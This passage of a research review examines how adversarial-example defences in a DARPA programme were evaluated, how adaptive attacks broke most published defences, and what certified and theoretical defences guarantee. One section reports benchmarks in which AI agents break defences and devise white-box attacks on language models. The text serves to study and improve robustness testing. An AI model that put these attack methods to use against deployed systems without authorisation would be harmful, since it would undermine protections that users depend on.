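The network keeps 95 per cent accuracy under this attack and appears robust. But the attacker only has to use the raw scores, where the drop from 200 to 150 is visible. Pintor and colleagues made that change and accuracy fell to 1 per cent, which showed that the defence had made adversarial examples harder to find but had not removed them.

An attack can fail even when the defence is not robust. One way evaluators can check for this is to remove the limit on how much the attacker may change the image. The attacker could then replace a tank with a bus, so an adversarial example certainly exists, and an attack that fails to find one is faulty.

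### Checking that an attack was strong enough

Pintor and colleagues turned this check and five others into automatic warnings. Each one corresponds to a way in which an attack based on gradients can fail:

| What goes wrong | Warning sign | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The attack cannot calculate a gradient | The gradient is zero or the calculation returns an error | Use a smooth approximation of the part that blocks it |
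| The gradient is mostly noise | Tiny random changes to the image alter the model's error by 10 per cent or more on average | Average the calculation over many random changes |
| The attack discards a success | It finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails | Keep the best image found |
| The attack stops too early | It is still making progress in its last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
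| The attack ignores part of the defence | Its images fool a simplified copy of the system but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the calculation |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the change | Give the attack a different quantity to optimise |

Pintor and colleagues found the third fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, on which GARD's Armory runs. Any Armory test that used this code would have had the same fault until somebody corrected it.

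The fault would also have inflated the measured robustness of some defences more than others. In Pintor and colleagues' tests, it affected 23 per cent of images with the noisy-gradient defence and 33 per cent with one that randomly transforms images. It did not appear with an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. An evaluator could therefore have measured P correctly but overestimated M, which would raise the DFOM.

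A warning does not prove that a defence is weak. Pintor and colleagues also checked six recent robust models, and every one triggered the last warning on at least 2 of 10 images. They concluded that the evaluations were unreliable, but they did not break the models. A defence that triggers no warnings may still be weak, because the six checks cover only known faults.

A more direct test is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, did this in four steps:

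1. Take a test image and make random variants of it. Some stay well within the size limit of the attack and others lie exactly on the limit.
2. Keep the defended network as it is, except for the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the two groups of variants apart, and skip the image if the layer cannot do so perfectly. The variants on the limit are now adversarial examples, because they are permitted changes that flip the network's answer.
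4. Run the attack from the defence's original evaluation on this modified network.

An attack that often misses planted adversarial examples is unlikely to find natural ones reliably. Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to succeed on at least 95 per cent of images to pass their test. They also compared each attack with random guessing, because passing is weak evidence that an attack works if random guessing can pass too.

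The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed. In one case, the attack found a planted example for only 4 per cent of images. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that part of the network kept changing its behaviour during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's accuracy dropped from the published 60 per cent to at most 1 per cent.

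Defences that include a detector need two versions of the test, because an attack may fool the classifier while ignoring the detector. The attack must find a planted example that the detector misses in the ordinary version, and one that it catches in the inverted version. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but should not pass both. The original attack on one such defence failed both. A new attack that took the detector into account lowered accuracy from 99 per cent to below 12 per cent.

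The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the researchers set the attack to move away from the model's own answer instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot detect this error because the modified network always starts with the correct answer. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time. Four attacks broke a defence but still failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks on those defences exist.

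Neither method had GARD funding, according to the acknowledgements. Pintor and colleagues thank Italian, Austrian and European Union funders, and Zimmermann and colleagues thank German ones. Carlini co-wrote both papers and the self-study course, but DARPA lists only the course among GARD's tools. Both papers appeared while the programme was running, so DARPA could have required a pass on a planted-example test before accepting any value of M, at least in its last evaluations.

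### AI agents as attackers

Writing an adaptive attack for every defence would now take much less work if AI agents could do it. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well they can. Of its 75 defences for image classifiers, 24 come from Google's self-study course and 51 use code from real research projects. They selected the 51 from more than 600,000 papers, and found that most of the candidates would not run even after a few hours of work.

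The agent receives the code of a defence, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them, and must alter the images so that the defended model gets them wrong. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones. This is a lenient standard by GARD's measures, since a defence whose accuracy drops from 90 to 44 per cent counts as broken but could still have a DFOM of 0.49.

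In the version of March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real defences. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, added results for Claude Opus 4 and for a combination of agents:

| Attacker | Self-study defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
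| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

(The March version is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving both 6 and 9 of the 51 real defences, or 12 and 18 per cent.)

The gap does not show that the real defences are more robust. The self-study defences also use ideas from published defences, but their code is short and clear, while research code is often messy and depends on old software. None of the agents in the March tests broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version does not have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of 35, or 31 per cent, still well below its 54 per cent on the self-study defences.

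Carlini and colleagues also recorded where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to process images in the form an attack requires. For 22 of these it produced code that could calculate gradients, for 13 it succeeded with a one-step attack, and for 11 it succeeded with a multi-step attack. Most of its failures therefore came before it had tested the defence's robustness. Treating such a failure as evidence for the defence would repeat the mistake that the self-study course is meant to correct.

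In March 2025, an agent's attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At those prices, GARD could have run an agent against every defence in every scenario, though it would still have needed people to check the failures.

There seem to be no published AutoAdvExBench scores for models released in 2026. Today's agents are far better at long software tasks, so the 2025 results probably understate their abilities. They can also invent attacks, which GARD did not let its own teams do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised white-box attacks on language models, outperforming more than 30 existing methods.

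## What the funded teams proved and built

DARPA paid for both theorems and working defences, but set accuracy targets only for the defences. The milestone for theory was publishable papers, though DARPA also expected every theory team to make progress in each phase on at least one of four problems: how to measure whether robustness carries over to new data, what makes models vulnerable, how defensible a given scenario is, and how much a defence costs.

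A paper's acknowledgements usually show which contract funded it. Two of the theory papers cite DARPA's agreement with the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. According to HigherGov, a database of US government awards, DARPA signed that agreement (*HR00112020003*) in December 2019 for one year and $174,000, then later extended it to February 2024 and raised its value to $3.1 million. The University of Maryland's agreement (*HR00112020007*) grew from $186,000 to $3.1 million, according to the same database. If the phases ran from December 2019, papers from 2020 belong to Phase 1 and papers from 2021 to Phase 2.

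### Learning to withstand every permitted attack

In the theory papers, an attacker is a rule U that lists, for each input x, everything the attacker may replace it with. For example, U(x) could contain every picture that differs from x by up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. The robust risk of a model h is the share of inputs for which this list contains at least one mistake:

R(h) = average over (x, y) of [1 if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), otherwise 0]

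Here y is the correct answer. One minus the robust risk is the model's accuracy under the best possible attack. Any measured M is only an upper limit on that accuracy. Theorists instead study when a learning procedure is guaranteed to make the robust risk small.

The answer depends on how flexible the models are. Researchers measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of a given type can label in every possible way. For example, models that answer "yes" to any number above some threshold and "no" to any number below it have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but none can answer "yes" to 3 and "no" to 7. A classic theorem states that a program can learn reliably from a limited number of examples exactly when this dimension is finite.

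Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning. That work had other funding, but the GARD results build on it. They also proved that for some types of model, no procedure that returns a single model of that type is guaranteed to succeed, however many examples it has. This may be a problem for adversarial training, which looks for the single network that does best under attack on the training data.

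The proof uses an artificial set of models and 3m inputs, far enough apart that an attacker cannot turn two of them into the same thing. The correct answer is always "yes", and every model gives it on all 3m inputs. But each model also has blind spots near m of the inputs, which are altered versions to which it answers "no". No two models share a blind spot. The learner receives m examples drawn from 2m of the inputs and has to choose a model from the set. It can avoid blind spots near those examples, but it must accept some elsewhere, with no information about which inputs will come up later. With a probability of at least 1/7, the chosen model has a robust risk above 1/8.

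A majority vote among three models would solve this problem. Since no two share a blind spot, at least two of the three are right about any altered input. The vote works because it is not itself one of the models in the set. The researchers left open whether real neural networks have such badly placed blind spots, but suggested trying combinations of models. One such method is bagging, in which many copies of a model learn from different random samples of the data and then vote.

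### Turning an ordinary learner into a robust one

The 2019 method was impractical, partly because it needed a subroutine that could already find a model with no errors under attack on the training data. With GARD money, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, asked whether any ordinary learning program would do instead. They proved that it would, inside a wrapper that works as follows:

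1. Add to the training data every altered version of every example, with the correct label.
2. Run the ordinary program on a random sample of this enlarged set. Reduce the weight of the altered examples that the resulting model gets right, draw a new sample and repeat. This is boosting, a standard way to combine mediocre models into a good one.
3. After enough rounds, at least five ninths of the models are right about each altered example, so a majority vote makes no mistakes on the enlarged set. Keep a small random selection of the models, just large enough to preserve that majority.
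4. Repeat the whole process on many small samples of the original examples, and combine the results with another vote.

The final vote makes no mistakes under attack on the training data, but it also has to work on new inputs. Suppose that k of the m training examples contain enough information to reconstruct it. If its robust risk were above ε, it would get all the other m − k examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). There are at most m^k ways to choose the k examples, so the chance that any of them produces a misleadingly good result is at most m^k (1 − ε)^(m−k). If δ is the largest acceptable chance of this, then with probability at least 1 − δ

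R ≤ (k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k)

With 10,000 training examples, k = 100 and δ = 0.05, the robust risk is at most 9.3 per cent. The formula does not include the number of possible attacks, and k does not grow with that number because the selection in step 3 is small. The defender therefore does not need more data when the attacker has more options.

Giving the attacker more options does increase the computing time. A CIFAR-10 thumbnail has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker can change each by up to 8 levels, each has up to 17 possible values, and the thumbnail has about 10^3,780 altered versions. The number of training runs the wrapper needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of this number, but with the constants in the proof it is still about a trillion. Nobody could list all the altered versions either, so Montasser and colleagues describe a way to sample from them.

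A better wrapper could reduce the number of runs, but the researchers proved that some learning tasks require at least about 2,400 runs with any wrapper of this kind. That figure assumes an attacker with the same number of options and an error requirement of 5 per cent.

In practice, developers search for harmful changes instead of listing every possible one. Montasser and colleagues represent this search by a "mistake oracle", which either returns an altered input that the model gets wrong or confirms that none exists. An ordinary learner may need as many searches as there are possible attacks. But some learners that update after each example are guaranteed to make at most L mistakes. Each successful search counts as one of these mistakes, so the process has to end. The learner needs at most 2(L/ε) ln(L/δ) searches.

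For example, suppose an alarm is connected to some of 100 switches, the learner doesn't know which, and the alarm sounds if any connected switch is on. A learner can work out which switches matter with at most 100 mistakes. To bring the robust risk down to 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, it needs at most about 37,000 searches.

Montasser and colleagues point out that adversarial training fits this pattern, with an attack such as PGD as the oracle. But PGD cannot confirm that no mistake exists, so the theorem does not apply to training with an imperfect attack.

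The 2020 theorems also assume that at least one model of the chosen type makes no mistakes under attack. No known image classifier comes close. Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network still misclassified more than a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images. The theorems don't cover poisoning, and someone still has to decide what U contains. They meet a milestone of publishable papers and address DARPA's questions about defensibility and cost, but would not have raised any defence's DFOM by themselves.

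The 2019 paper left two questions open. The first was which types of model a program can learn robustly. During GARD, with money from the same Chicago agreement, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) characterised these types in *Adversarially Robust Learning* and gave a learner that is optimal in the worst case. The second question was how much data robust learning needs, and the 2019 bound could grow exponentially with the VC dimension. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) proved that linear growth is enough, using the voting method that the 2019 paper had suggested. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) followed a month later.

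### A guarantee against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof about one system and one image. Levine and Feizi (2020) built one at the University of Maryland, described in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. The attacker they consider can choose any square of a given size, anywhere in the image, and paint anything inside it. Their acknowledgements list GARD's solicitation number, HR001119S0026, among several funding sources.

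The defence uses a neural network to classify an image from a narrow vertical band, with everything else blanked out. On CIFAR-10, the band is 4 pixels wide and the image 32, so the band has 32 possible positions if it wraps around at the edge. At each position, the network can vote for one class, vote for several, or abstain if the band contains nothing useful. The defence then outputs the class with the most votes.

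A patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of these bands. In each one, the worst it can do is remove a vote from the leading class and add one to a rival, which reduces the lead by 2. If the leading class is more than 16 votes ahead, no patch of this size can change the answer, whatever method the attacker used to design it. For a patch m pixels wide and a band s pixels wide, the required lead is

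2(m + s − 1)

with one more vote if the system's rule for breaking ties favours the rival.

Vertical bands work well because they keep neighbouring pixels together. A 4-pixel band contains 128 of the thumbnail's 1,024 pixels and has a 25 per cent chance of touching the patch. If the 128 pixels were scattered at random, as in an earlier defence by the same two researchers, they would include part of the patch about 96 per cent of the time.

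With so few possible bands, the system can also count every vote. The earlier method had to estimate the result from 10,000 to 100,000 random samples and allow for error. On CIFAR-10 validation images, counting all the bands instead of sampling raised certified accuracy from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent.

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly and with a large enough lead. Levine and Feizi compared theirs with the first certified patch defence, which PingYeh Chiang, Tom Goldstein and others had published shortly before:

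| Images | Patch, in pixels | Certified | No attack | Chiang's team, certified | Chiang's team, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 × 5 | 52.4% | 96.5% | 60.4% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 5 | 57.6% | 83.8% | 30.3% | 47.8% |
| ImageNet | 42 × 42 | 13.9% | 44.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

The new defence nearly doubled certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and made far fewer mistakes on ordinary images. Training took 2.5 hours on one graphics processor instead of 15.4. Chiang's team still had higher certified accuracy on handwritten digits.

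The width of the band determines the balance between accuracy and protection. These are Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST validation images, which are 28 pixels wide, for 5-pixel patches:

| Band width | Lead needed, in votes | Accuracy with no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 93.2% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 12 | 96.8% | 53.2% |
| 4 | 16 | 97.9% | 33.0% |
| 6 | 20 | 98.3% | 21.5% |
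| 9 | 26 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

A wider band shows the network more of the digit, but the patch then touches more bands. Abstention also matters, because many bands in an image of a handwritten digit are completely black. With 2-pixel bands, certified accuracy was only 19.2 per cent when the network had to name exactly one class for each band.

A certificate is unusually useful for computing DFOM because no permitted attack can push M below the certified accuracy. If an undefended CIFAR-10 network scores 95.2 per cent, as Madry's did, and a patch reduces that to zero, the defence's unofficial DFOM is between 0.60 (from the certified accuracy) and 0.88 (from the accuracy with no attack).

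On those assumptions, the defence is certain to pass the Phase 1 DFOM target of 0.3, which applied when the defence came out. It would pass even if the undefended network kept 41 per cent of its accuracy under attack. It might also pass the Phase 2 target of 0.7, but it could not reach the Phase 3 target of 0.95 because it makes too many mistakes on ordinary images.

The ImageNet result is much weaker, and DARPA had asked for tests on that scale. If a patch reduces undefended accuracy to zero, the certificate guarantees a DFOM of 0.3 only when the undefended network scores below 46 per cent with no attack, and ordinary ImageNet networks score far higher. The actual DFOM may well be higher than the certificate guarantees. Levine and Feizi compared their certified accuracy of 13.9 per cent with the 14 per cent that the best uncertified defence had kept after Chiang's team attacked it. However,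 the uncertified defence classified about 71 per cent of unattacked images correctly, compared with 44.6 per cent for theirs.

The guarantee also covers photographs that already contain a patch. If the winning class has the required lead, the system would have given the same answer without the patch. This does not establish that the answer is correct, because a network can misclassify an unaltered image with high confidence.

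The guarantee depends on the size of the patch in the image, which an attacker in the physical world can increase by moving closer. A sticker that is 5 pixels wide from 20 metres away is 10 pixels wide from 10 metres, which raises the required lead on CIFAR-10 from 16 votes to 26 out of 32. Two separate 5-pixel patches could touch 16 bands, so the proof would require all 32 votes to go to one class and none to any rival.

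*Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence against several patches at once, argues that such limits do not suit medical images, where disturbances may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places. It also criticises assumptions about patch placement, but Levine and Feizi's guarantee for a single square patch holds at any position.

### Patches on object detectors

Levine and Feizi's proof applies to systems that give one label to a whole image, but many GARD scenarios used object detectors.

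*Segment and Complete* defends these detectors by removing the patch before the image reaches them. A neural network called a segmenter marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. The researchers attack the segmenter during training so that it learns to mark patches designed to evade it. Shape completion then fills in the parts the segmenter missed, and the system blanks out the whole area.

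Shape completion is also guaranteed to cover the whole patch if the segmenter makes few enough errors. Suppose the real patch is a square of 20 by 20 pixels, and the segmenter misses 15 of its pixels and wrongly marks 10 others. It is then wrong at 25 pixels, a count known as the Hamming distance. If the system blanks out every square that differs from the marked area by up to 30 pixels, it must blank out the real patch. The guarantee fails if an attacker can cause 31 errors, so it is weaker than Levine and Feizi's certificate, which holds however badly the network behaves on the bands that touch the patch.

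In tests on COCO's everyday photographs and xView's satellite images, the defence was more robust than its competitors, even against strong adaptive attacks. It also worked against patch shapes, sizes and attack methods not used in its training, and reduced the success of targeted attacks with printed patches. Performance on ordinary images did not drop, so the defence avoids the limit on DFOM that made Phase 3 impossible for Levine and Feizi's classifier. To reach 0.95, however, it would still have to restore nearly all the performance lost to attacks.

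### Changes that people cannot see

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, a University of Maryland paper, Laidlaw (2020) tried to cover every change to an image that a person would not notice, rather than one type of change chosen in advance. Such changes could include a slight shift in colour or shape as well as a small change in brightness at each pixel. People cannot judge millions of training images, so the method uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures would look to a human. In the notation of the theory papers, U(x) becomes the set of all images within a certain estimated distance of x.

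Perceptual adversarial training works like the Madry defence, except that the attack searches this larger set. Laidlaw tested the models on five types of attack not used in training. Their accuracy against all five together was more than twice that of the next best model.

That result implies a DIBD above 2 if the next best model serves as the baseline, because (M − P)/(B − P) must exceed 2 when M is greater than 2B and P is below B. It would have met both the Phase 1 image target of 1.3, which applied when the paper appeared in June 2020, and the Phase 2 target. But the defence may still have recovered little of the lost accuracy, since a rise from, for example, 5 to 11 per cent also more than doubles accuracy.

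Perceptual training does not cover plainly visible attacks, such as a sticker on a tank. It also depends on a neural network's estimate of human vision, and an attacker may be able to find images where that estimate is wrong.

### Speech and speakers

For sound, researchers at Johns Hopkins University focused on cleaning the recording before the model receives it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), which names GARD in its funding note, compares this approach with adversarial training and chooses it as more general. A developer can put the same cleaning step in front of different speech recognisers without retraining them. By 2021 the researchers could also cite attacks on speech recognition that still worked after simulated echoes and other distortions of a real room. DARPA had found no such attacks in 2019, so its evaluators now had more published methods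 to draw on.

*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) followed the set-up of GARD's then most recent speaker identification evaluation and took its attacks from Armory.

One defence passes the recording through a vocoder, a neural network that rebuilds a voice from a description of its frequencies over time. The rebuilt voice should sound like the same person but lack the fine detail the attacker added. The researchers also combined the vocoder with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to hide whatever remains of the attack.

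An adaptive attacker would need a change that survives when the vocoder rebuilds the audio. Finding one is in one respect easier than with MP3 compression, because the vocoder is a neural network and the attacker can calculate gradients through it. Calculating those gradients and averaging over the random noise take more computing time.

The researchers kept the test small because attacks on audio take a lot of computing time. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change that still fools the model, takes hundreds of steps for each recording.

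### Poisoning

GARD also partly funded *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a broad survey of poisoning attacks and defences. The survey concludes that the field lacked controlled comparisons between methods. Two of the contributors, Avi Schwarzschild and Micah Goldblum, also worked on *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, which ran the same attack against several networks.

### Gains, costs and unfamiliar attacks

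The funded work made its clearest gains against patches, but the defences had very different drawbacks. Levine and Feizi's defence is about 11 percentage points less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images than Madry's undefended network. Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a patch always fools the undefended network and all mistakes are equally serious, the defence is sure to reduce total mistakes when more than 17 per cent of images contain a patch, and cannot reduce them when fewer than 12 per cent do.

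Few users face that many attacks, but a mistake planned by an attacker may do more harm than an ordinary one. If it is ten times as serious, the 17 per cent threshold falls to 2 per cent. The ImageNet version is much harder to justify. If all mistakes are equally serious, the defence is sure to make fewer of them than a typical undefended network, which scores 83.1 per cent in Bunzel's tally, only if at least 73 per cent of images contain a patch.

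The defences also differ in when they need the most computation. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but the finished network classifies an image in one pass. Levine and Feizi's network takes relatively little computation to train but needs 32 passes for each CIFAR-10 thumbnail, one for every band, and more for larger images because they have more columns. Montasser and colleagues' wrapper would be impossible to train for images on any realistic budget.

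The defences worked best against new attacks that resembled the ones they were designed for. *Segment and Complete* worked against new kinds of patches, and Laidlaw's models resisted new kinds of changes that people would not notice. Levine and Feizi tested their patch defence on 500 CIFAR-10 images, first with patches and then with small changes to every pixel, which were outside its intended range. Against the patch attacks, which used a smooth copy of the system to obtain gradients, the defended network was far more robust than an undefended one, and its accuracy stayed above the certified level. Changes to every pixel reach all 32 bands, so the certificate no longer applies, and the defended network did somewhat worse than the undefended one.

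## How defences fared when attackers adapted to them

Most published defences against adversarial examples lost much or all of their apparent robustness once someone designed an attack for them. The best evidence comes from three reviews published between 2017 and 2020, in which researchers attacked 32 defences and beat or weakened 30. The two that held were both forms of adversarial training.

| Year | Defences attacked | How the researchers chose them | Result |
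|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 detectors of adversarial images | The first seven papers on the subject | Attacks got past all 10 |
| 2018 | 9 defences from one conference | Every accepted paper that claimed white-box robustness without a proof | 6 failed completely, 1 partly, 2 held |
| 2020 | 13 defences from three conferences | A range of different ideas | All 13 lost much of their claimed robustness |

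The 2018 review is the best guide to how common the problem was, because it covered a whole conference. The 2020 team picked defences to illustrate different ideas, but reported the result for every one. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three reviews, so the record depends heavily on one researcher and his collaborators. The teams released their code, so others can check their results. The 2020 team also wrote to the inventors of all 13 defences. One group did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

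### Ten detectors

By 2017 many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six did much worse than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. Some of the inventors had tested theirs with older, weaker attacks.

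One detector added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a network that recognised the ten handwritten digits. It caught 98.5 per cent of the attacks that Carlini and Wagner had calculated against the original network. When they ran the same attack on the new network, it succeeded every time, with changes to the image that were only about 10 per cent larger than before.

Against attackers with full knowledge, five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. These results support DARPA's later decision to ask for larger datasets and its refusal to accept detection alone as a defence.

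*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested attacks on several combined defences, including a set of detectors that had each looked promising alone. The combinations were not significantly harder to beat than the individual defences.

### How a defence can hide its mistakes

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attributed seven of the failures at the 2018 conference to defences that, like defensive distillation, hid the gradient without removing the network's mistakes. The gradient is the slope of the network's error, and PGD follows it.

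Thermometer encoding, for example, changes how a network receives a pixel's brightness. An ordinary network receives one number, such as 0.66. With ten-level thermometer encoding it receives ten digits, 1111110000, where the number of ones shows the brightness. Raising the brightness to 0.67 changes none of the digits, but raising it just past 0.70 flips one from 0 to 1. The error therefore stays flat and then jumps, so PGD has no slope to follow.

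The defence's inventors wrote an attack specifically for the encoded digits and used it in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, the trained network was 80 per cent accurate under that attack.

Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding by replacing its steps with ramps, so that each digit rose gradually as the pixel got brighter. They used the ramps only to work out how to change the image, then tested the changed image on the original network. Accuracy fell to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent they measured for the Madry defence, which is adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding's inventors had trained their network against a weak attack, which did not make it resistant to a stronger one.

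In GARD's terms, with the Madry defence as the baseline, an undefended accuracy of 95 per cent and a drop to zero under attack, the scores are:

| | Inventors' attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the defence (M) | 80% | 30% |
| DFOM | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| DIBD | 1.70 | 0.64 |

In the left-hand column, the defence meets the Phase 1 targets on both measures and the Phase 2 target on DFOM. Even in the right-hand column, its DFOM is just above the Phase 1 target of 0.3. Only the DIBD shows that the encoding made adversarial training worse, which is a good argument for requiring a baseline, as DARPA does.

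The inventors' own results showed that the 80 per cent figure was too high. They had also tried a blind attack, using images calculated on an ordinary adversarially trained network, and it had lowered accuracy to 67 per cent. An attacker who knows everything about a network can always copy one who knows nothing, so should never do worse.

Other defences at the conference failed in related ways:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the inventors' tests | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
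|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding without adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws each image to look more typical | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from small pieces of clean ones, and similar changes | ImageNet | Over 60% for the best | 0% |

The inventors of random resizing had considered an attack that accounted for many more of the possible sizes and positions, but dismissed it as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack by averaging the gradient over random samples. They argued that evaluators should not put artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, since making an adversarial image take ten seconds to find instead of one does not meaningfully improve security.

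Defense-GAN, the defence that partially failed, replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. The adapted attack succeeded on 45 per cent of handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator could produce adversarial digits, so a perfect version of the defence would have passed them to the classifier unchanged. The real version resisted some attacks because it reproduced its inputs imperfectly.

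### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

These results changed how researchers tested their work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that the share of new defences whose inventors tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Most of the 13 defences it reviewed had gone through such tests, but all 13 still failed against the paper's attacks, which in most cases reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model.

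Many inventors had tested their defences by reusing an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without rethinking it. One detector, for instance, added random noise to an image and flagged the image if the network's scores changed too much. Its inventors averaged their attack over the noise, which is the usual way of dealing with randomness, and few of the attacks got through. But the attack also made the network unusually confident in its wrong answer, which the detector detected. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the scores match those of an ordinary picture from another class, and the detection rate fell from the claimed 71.4 per cent to zero.

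The largest drop came from k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer (a tenth of them in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are largest, so the network's error jumps erratically and the gradient at any point is correct only for an extremely small area around it. With adversarial training added, the inventors reported 50.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 20 to 40 steps.

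Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps and found that it produced adversarial images only by luck. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall direction. After 100 steps the network's accuracy was 0.16 per cent. With adversarial training alone, the network would have classified close to half of the images correctly, so adding the extra defence had removed the protection that the training provided.

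The reviewers used existing techniques, and said that researchers already had the tools for a proper evaluation but were using them badly. A broad reading of GARD's published-attacks rule would therefore probably have allowed all 13 attacks. But no single method worked on every defence, so evaluators had to study each one separately. An evaluator who ran the same "adaptive" attack on every GARD defence would have repeated the inventors' mistake.

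### What this means for GARD's own defences

None of the three reviews covers a defence that GARD funded. The first two predate the programme, and the 2020 review covers papers from just before GARD's teams began work. The GARD-funded defences therefore have to be judged by the evidence for each one and by how similar ideas have fared.

Levine and Feizi's patch defence is the best protected against adaptive attacks, because no attack within its stated limits can push its accuracy below the certified level.

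*Segment and Complete*, which removes patches before an object detector processes the image, did well against strong adaptive attacks that its inventors wrote. Such a test deserves only moderate confidence, because most of the 13 defences in the 2020 review had also passed adaptive attacks written by their inventors.

The vocoder defence for speech rebuilds a voice recording to try to remove the attacker's changes, much as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN rebuild an image. The similarity is worrying because PixelDefend kept only 9 per cent accuracy once attackers accounted for the rebuilding. Speech may be different, and the vocoder defence also adds random noise, but the combination needs to be tested against an attack designed for it before anyone can rely on its scores.

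Laidlaw's perceptual training is a form of adversarial training, the family of defences that has held up best against adaptive attacks. But an attack tailored to it would also have to target its estimate of human vision.

Without a tailored attack by outsiders, a high DFOM for any of the uncertified defences could be as misleading as thermometer encoding's 0.84.

### Defences that held

Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for the Madry defence or for cascade adversarial training, a related method. The claimed accuracy of cascade training was only 16 per cent against changes half the usual size, compared with over 70 per cent for the Madry defence against changes of that size. Athalye's team credited Madry's team with having already checked for all the signs of hidden gradients.

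The Madry defence has lasted well since then. The 2017 paper reported 45.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust models, lists a network from the same paper at 44.0 per cent under a much stronger set of attacks. Measured accuracy has therefore fallen by less than two percentage points after eight years of improvements in attacks.

If its proof is right, a certified defence guarantees a minimum accuracy against any attack within the limits the proof assumes. RobustBench includes one network proven to get at least 32.24 per cent of CIFAR-10 images right under any permitted attack. Actual attacks bring it down to 32.64 per cent, so even a perfect attacker could lower that by only another 0.4 points. In exchange for this guarantee, the network gets just 44.7 per cent of ordinary images right, compared with 94.8 per cent for an undefended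 one. Its DFOM is 0.34, which meets the Phase 1 target but falls far short of the Phase 2 target.

Adversarial training directly improves the network's answers on altered images, and a certificate proves that the answers cannot change. Unlike the defences that failed, neither depends on making the attacker's calculation difficult.

### The trend on RobustBench

RobustBench is a leaderboard that grew out of the effort to test defences consistently. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues write in *RobustBench* that the field had already produced more than 3,000 papers without making clear which methods worked. The leaderboard tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020).

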